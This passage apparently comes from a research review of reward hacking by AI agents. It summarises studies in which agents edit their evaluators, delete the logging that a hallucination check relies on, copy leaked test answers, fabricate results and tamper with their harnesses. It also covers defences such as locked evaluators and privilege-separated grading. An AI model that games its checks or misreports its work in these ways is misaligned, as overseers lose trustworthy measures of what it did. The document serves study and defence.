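| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models show a gap, which suggests that they benefited from the false view. None came near the maximum observed reward of about 55, so they were far from exploiting it fully. The prompt gave the models the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the reward, and they weren't trained on the score, so a model could have stepped on the tile just to see what it did.

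Another gridworld shows that a good score can be misleading about a model's reasons. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on this test of whether agents let people interrupt them, but its recorded reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the rewards in four other gridworlds. Where observed and hidden reward differed, training raised the observed reward without improving the hidden one. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding habit quickly, and they stuck with it before discovering anything safer. Because these were cases of specification gaming, such as stepping back and forth over one rewarded tile in a boat race, they don't show whether training would teach a model to falsify its view of the tomatoes.

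### Agents that can edit their evaluator

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues ran an early experiment with a directly editable reward function, training language models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function (route 2), although no one had trained them to do so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1% of trials in environments held back from training. Neither retraining the models not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior. Such an artificial sequence of environments may not arise in ordinary training, according to the review.

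In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that had no such preparation. The agents ran on two open models, TinyLlama and a larger Qwen model, and worked on machine-learning projects such as predicting credit risk. Each project folder contained the data, the training code and the script that computed the final score. The agents could propose edits to any file in the folder. Atinafu and Cohen prompted them to improve the score and did not mention tampering.

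An agent could cheat by editing the evaluator or by letting the training code read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of restrictions. Under each set, they ran scripted attacks that tried both methods, and then agents that acted on their own.

| Restrictions | Scripted attacks that worked | Compromised runs by agents acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| None | Editing the evaluator, reading test data | 50% |
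| Evaluator locked | Reading test data | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | Editing the evaluator | 50% |
| Both | None | 0% |

All the agents' own attempts involved the evaluator, and none involved reading the test data during training. Changing the evaluation script is again route 2, because the script is the rule that turns the agent's work into a score. But the score only appeared in the run's output and was not used to train the models or choose which version to keep.

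The 50% is hard to interpret. Two agent designs contributed the same number of runs, so one might have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any proposed edit to the main evaluation script as an attempt, whether or not it raised the score. Their checks correctly flagged none of the control runs, but the agent made no edits in those runs, so they don't test whether the checks can distinguish a harmless change to the evaluator from a dishonest one.

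More capable models also cheat when they control their own evaluation. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 38 research tasks. Each model had one session of up to an hour per task to reach a pass mark. It could inspect files, run the visible scorer and revise its work. The instructions neither asked for cheating nor forbade it.

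The models cheated in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, where they had some control over how the result was evaluated, but in only 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific piece of working code. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. In one task, which was to certify a model's performance, every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. A separate evaluator model judged whether each run involved cheating, using the full record of the session and automatic checks for changes to the scorer.

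Few of the known methods involved changing the scorer. Huang and colleagues analysed 500 successful cheats from a second experiment that allowed the models to game the scorer. The models used leaked test answers in 403 cases, fabricated a result in 27, and tampered with the scorer in 24. One submission looked like an ordinary prediction model but secretly altered a standard function that the scorer used. The models could access the test answers on every task, which made leakage unusually easy. Even so, they had write access and permission to cheat, and they usually copied the answers.

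This also makes it risky to treat overall rates of "reward hacking" as rates of wireheading. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. This is evidence that knowing a score is false doesn't stop an agent from submitting it, but much weaker evidence about whether the agent would rewrite the code that produces the score.

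### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents go further and edit the code that runs them to try to perform better next time. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical relative of Schmidhuber's design in which each agent writes a modified version of its own code. A coding benchmark scores each new version, and a program chooses which versions produce the next ones, favouring those with high scores and few existing offspring. The scores are not used to train the language model inside the agents, which stays fixed.

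Over 80 rounds, the agents' performance on one coding benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements also helped with other models and benchmarks, so the higher scores were not simply false. The agents could edit their own code but not the program that chose which versions would reproduce.

Even so, one version of the agent, number 114, cheated in a separate experiment meant to stop hallucinations, such as an agent's claim to have used a tool when it had not. The check for hallucinations relied on a log of the agent's actions. Version 114 removed this logging, so it got a high score without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. An earlier version, number 96, had made real progress without cheating.

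Version 114 fits route 4 because it changed the code that supplied the scoring rule's input and left the rule itself unchanged. As with Eurisko's H59, selection could favour the cheat even if it was not planned. Agents cheated this way more often when Zhang and colleagues did not hide the checking functions from them.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes of this kind in the published records of five systems. They call a change harness tampering if it breaks a condition that self-improvement relies on, and they classify each change by where it occurs and what it breaks. The table lists the five places. The right-hand column, which compares them with the routes, is not part of their scheme.

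| Place in the harness | What the code there does | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Loads and runs a version of the agent | 3 or 4, if the change falsifies what the evaluator reads |
| Evaluation | Turns the agent's output into a score | 2 |
| Selection | Decides which versions to keep | None |
| Recording | Stores scores, versions and decisions | 1, if the stored score is what counts later |
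| Propagation | Passes code, records or memory to the next round | None |

Wang and colleagues then ask which of seven conditions no longer holds:

- Measurement validity: the score supports the claim that people make from it.
- Representational fidelity: a record matches what happened.
- Procedural integrity: the code follows the required procedure.
- Authorization: the agent stays within the files and actions it may use.
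- Protected state: files that must not change remain intact.
- Provenance: each result belongs to the right version, run and source.
- Completeness: no required part is missing.

For example, a change that replaces a correctly computed accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it belongs under recording and breaks representational fidelity. The scheme covers more than the six routes, since an agent that reads a forbidden file has tampered with its harness but may not have altered the computation of its score.

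### How often the audit found tampering

Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the code changes from each round of self-improvement. The table shows how often it reported tampering. The last column gives the average number of changes reported as tampering that were still present in the best agent at the end, including those it inherited.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings in the final best agent |
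|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS, HyperAgents, AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine search for better agent designs or workflows. ScientistOne does research and doesn't rewrite its own harness, but it can change the folders and settings it works in. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, and recording accounted for 30% of those in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

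In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some changes from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Lasting edits are more serious in these systems because each new version starts with a copy of its parent's code. An early change to a logging routine can therefore affect the scores of all later versions that inherit it. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 rounds, so tampering had less time to accumulate.

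Wang and colleagues label each change by comparing the code before and after, without considering what the model was trying to do or whether the new version benefited. A clumsy edit that drops a required test can count as tampering even if it lowers the score. The 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore not the share of rounds in which it inflated its benchmark results.

To measure the auditor's accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real code changes, one that broke a condition and a harmless one with the same apparent purpose. The auditor located 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless controls. The 6.3% is a rate per edit, but the table counts whole rounds, which can contain many edits. If a round contained ten independent edits as easy to misjudge as the controls, the auditor would wrongly flag at least one of them about 48% of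 the time. Most ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than the controls, which were written to resemble tampering. The auditor also misses real cases, so the table could overcount or undercount rounds with tampering.

### Moving the score out of the agent's reach

Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of the script stored outside the agent's folder. The agent could still edit its own copy, but this no longer affected the reported score. The fall from 50% to zero therefore results from the design and doesn't show that the agents became more honest. Locking made the agents' runs about 25% to 31% longer, partly because the system ran extra checks.

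A clean copy of the script protects the scoring rule but not the rule's inputs. An agent could still use the test data, as the scripted attacks showed. The evaluator also usually has to run a program to grade it, which gives the program a chance to interfere with the tests or their results. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), most evaluation systems still trust results from an environment that the agent's code can control. The paper describes one model, tested by the evaluation organisation METR, that replaced its evaluator with a stand-in that accepted every submission.

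Their remedy borrows the principle of privilege separation from computer security, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Their system, SplitBench, grades an agent's work in three steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies the result into a fresh one.
2. A trusted component outside that environment sends in the input for each test. The agent's program runs there and returns an output.
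3. The trusted component compares the output with the expected answer, which never leaves its possession, and decides the score.

Even if the agent's code takes over the entire test environment, it can't change its score or the scoring rule, because both are elsewhere. The code can still return false outputs, but they earn credit only if they match answers the agent hasn't seen. This makes it much harder for the agent to raise its score by falsifying observations.

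Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new grader gave the same result as the original ones on 98.7% of attempts. They then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to all the grading code except the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were too weak to separate wrong solutions from right ones, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

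Simpler precautions can also help. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat, including reading hidden files and changing the evaluator. Restricting what the models could access in the environment lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

A repair can easily block one exploit and leave another open. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that stopped agents from reading a protected test in a project's history. The original exploit failed when the researchers replayed it, but one of seven new attempts found another copy of the test in the environment. After they removed that copy too, no later attempt reached the test. A repair therefore needs to be tested with new agents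 that are free to look for other exploits.

### Weaker and stronger models on the same test

Researchers comparing models have so far counted many kinds of cheating, and their results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more or less. They could better test whether capable agents wirehead more by giving several generations of models the same editable evaluator and counting only the edits to it.

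Luo and colleagues examined successful runs by successive models on five benchmarks, looking for deliberate violations, in which a model knowingly exploited the evaluation or misrepresented its work. The figures below are for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects. Each compares models on tasks they had all passed, and the latest two figures come from somewhat smaller sets of tasks.

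| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The most common violation was looking up the reference solution in the project's history. This leaves the reward computation intact, so it isn't one of the six routes, but it shows that later models could find opportunities that earlier ones had missed. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, there were 70 on which only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and one on which only GPT-5.1 did.

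The falls in cheating are as large as the rises. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison, but this explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the falls to better alignment, because the tests gave models different access to the internet and to project histories. For the same reason, the earlier rises may not reflect capability alone.

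Thaman's benchmark includes two closely related models from DeepSeek, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. This suggests that training on reward increases cheating, although the rest of their later training also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable model from Anthropic, never cheated on the standard tasks, so capability alone doesn't determine the rate.

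Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is manageable. This fits the calculation for the cleaning robot, which has more reason to make an edit when honest work earns less reward. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it could cheat less on the same test and still cheat on the harder work people give it.

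Huang and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and how often it cheated spontaneously. The rate of cheating had a correlation of 0.11 with a general index of ability and −0.41 with a programming benchmark. The first comparison included only 16 models, so it could easily have missed a real trend. The type of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the model did.

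*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents programming projects with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. It uses the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The difference between the pass rates also grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of results, it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

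Some of these agents cheated openly, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer can, without trying to cheat, write features that work separately and fail together, so part of stronger models' advantage may be that they write better software. The agents left the evaluator intact, so even the deliberate cases were specification gaming rather than wireheading.
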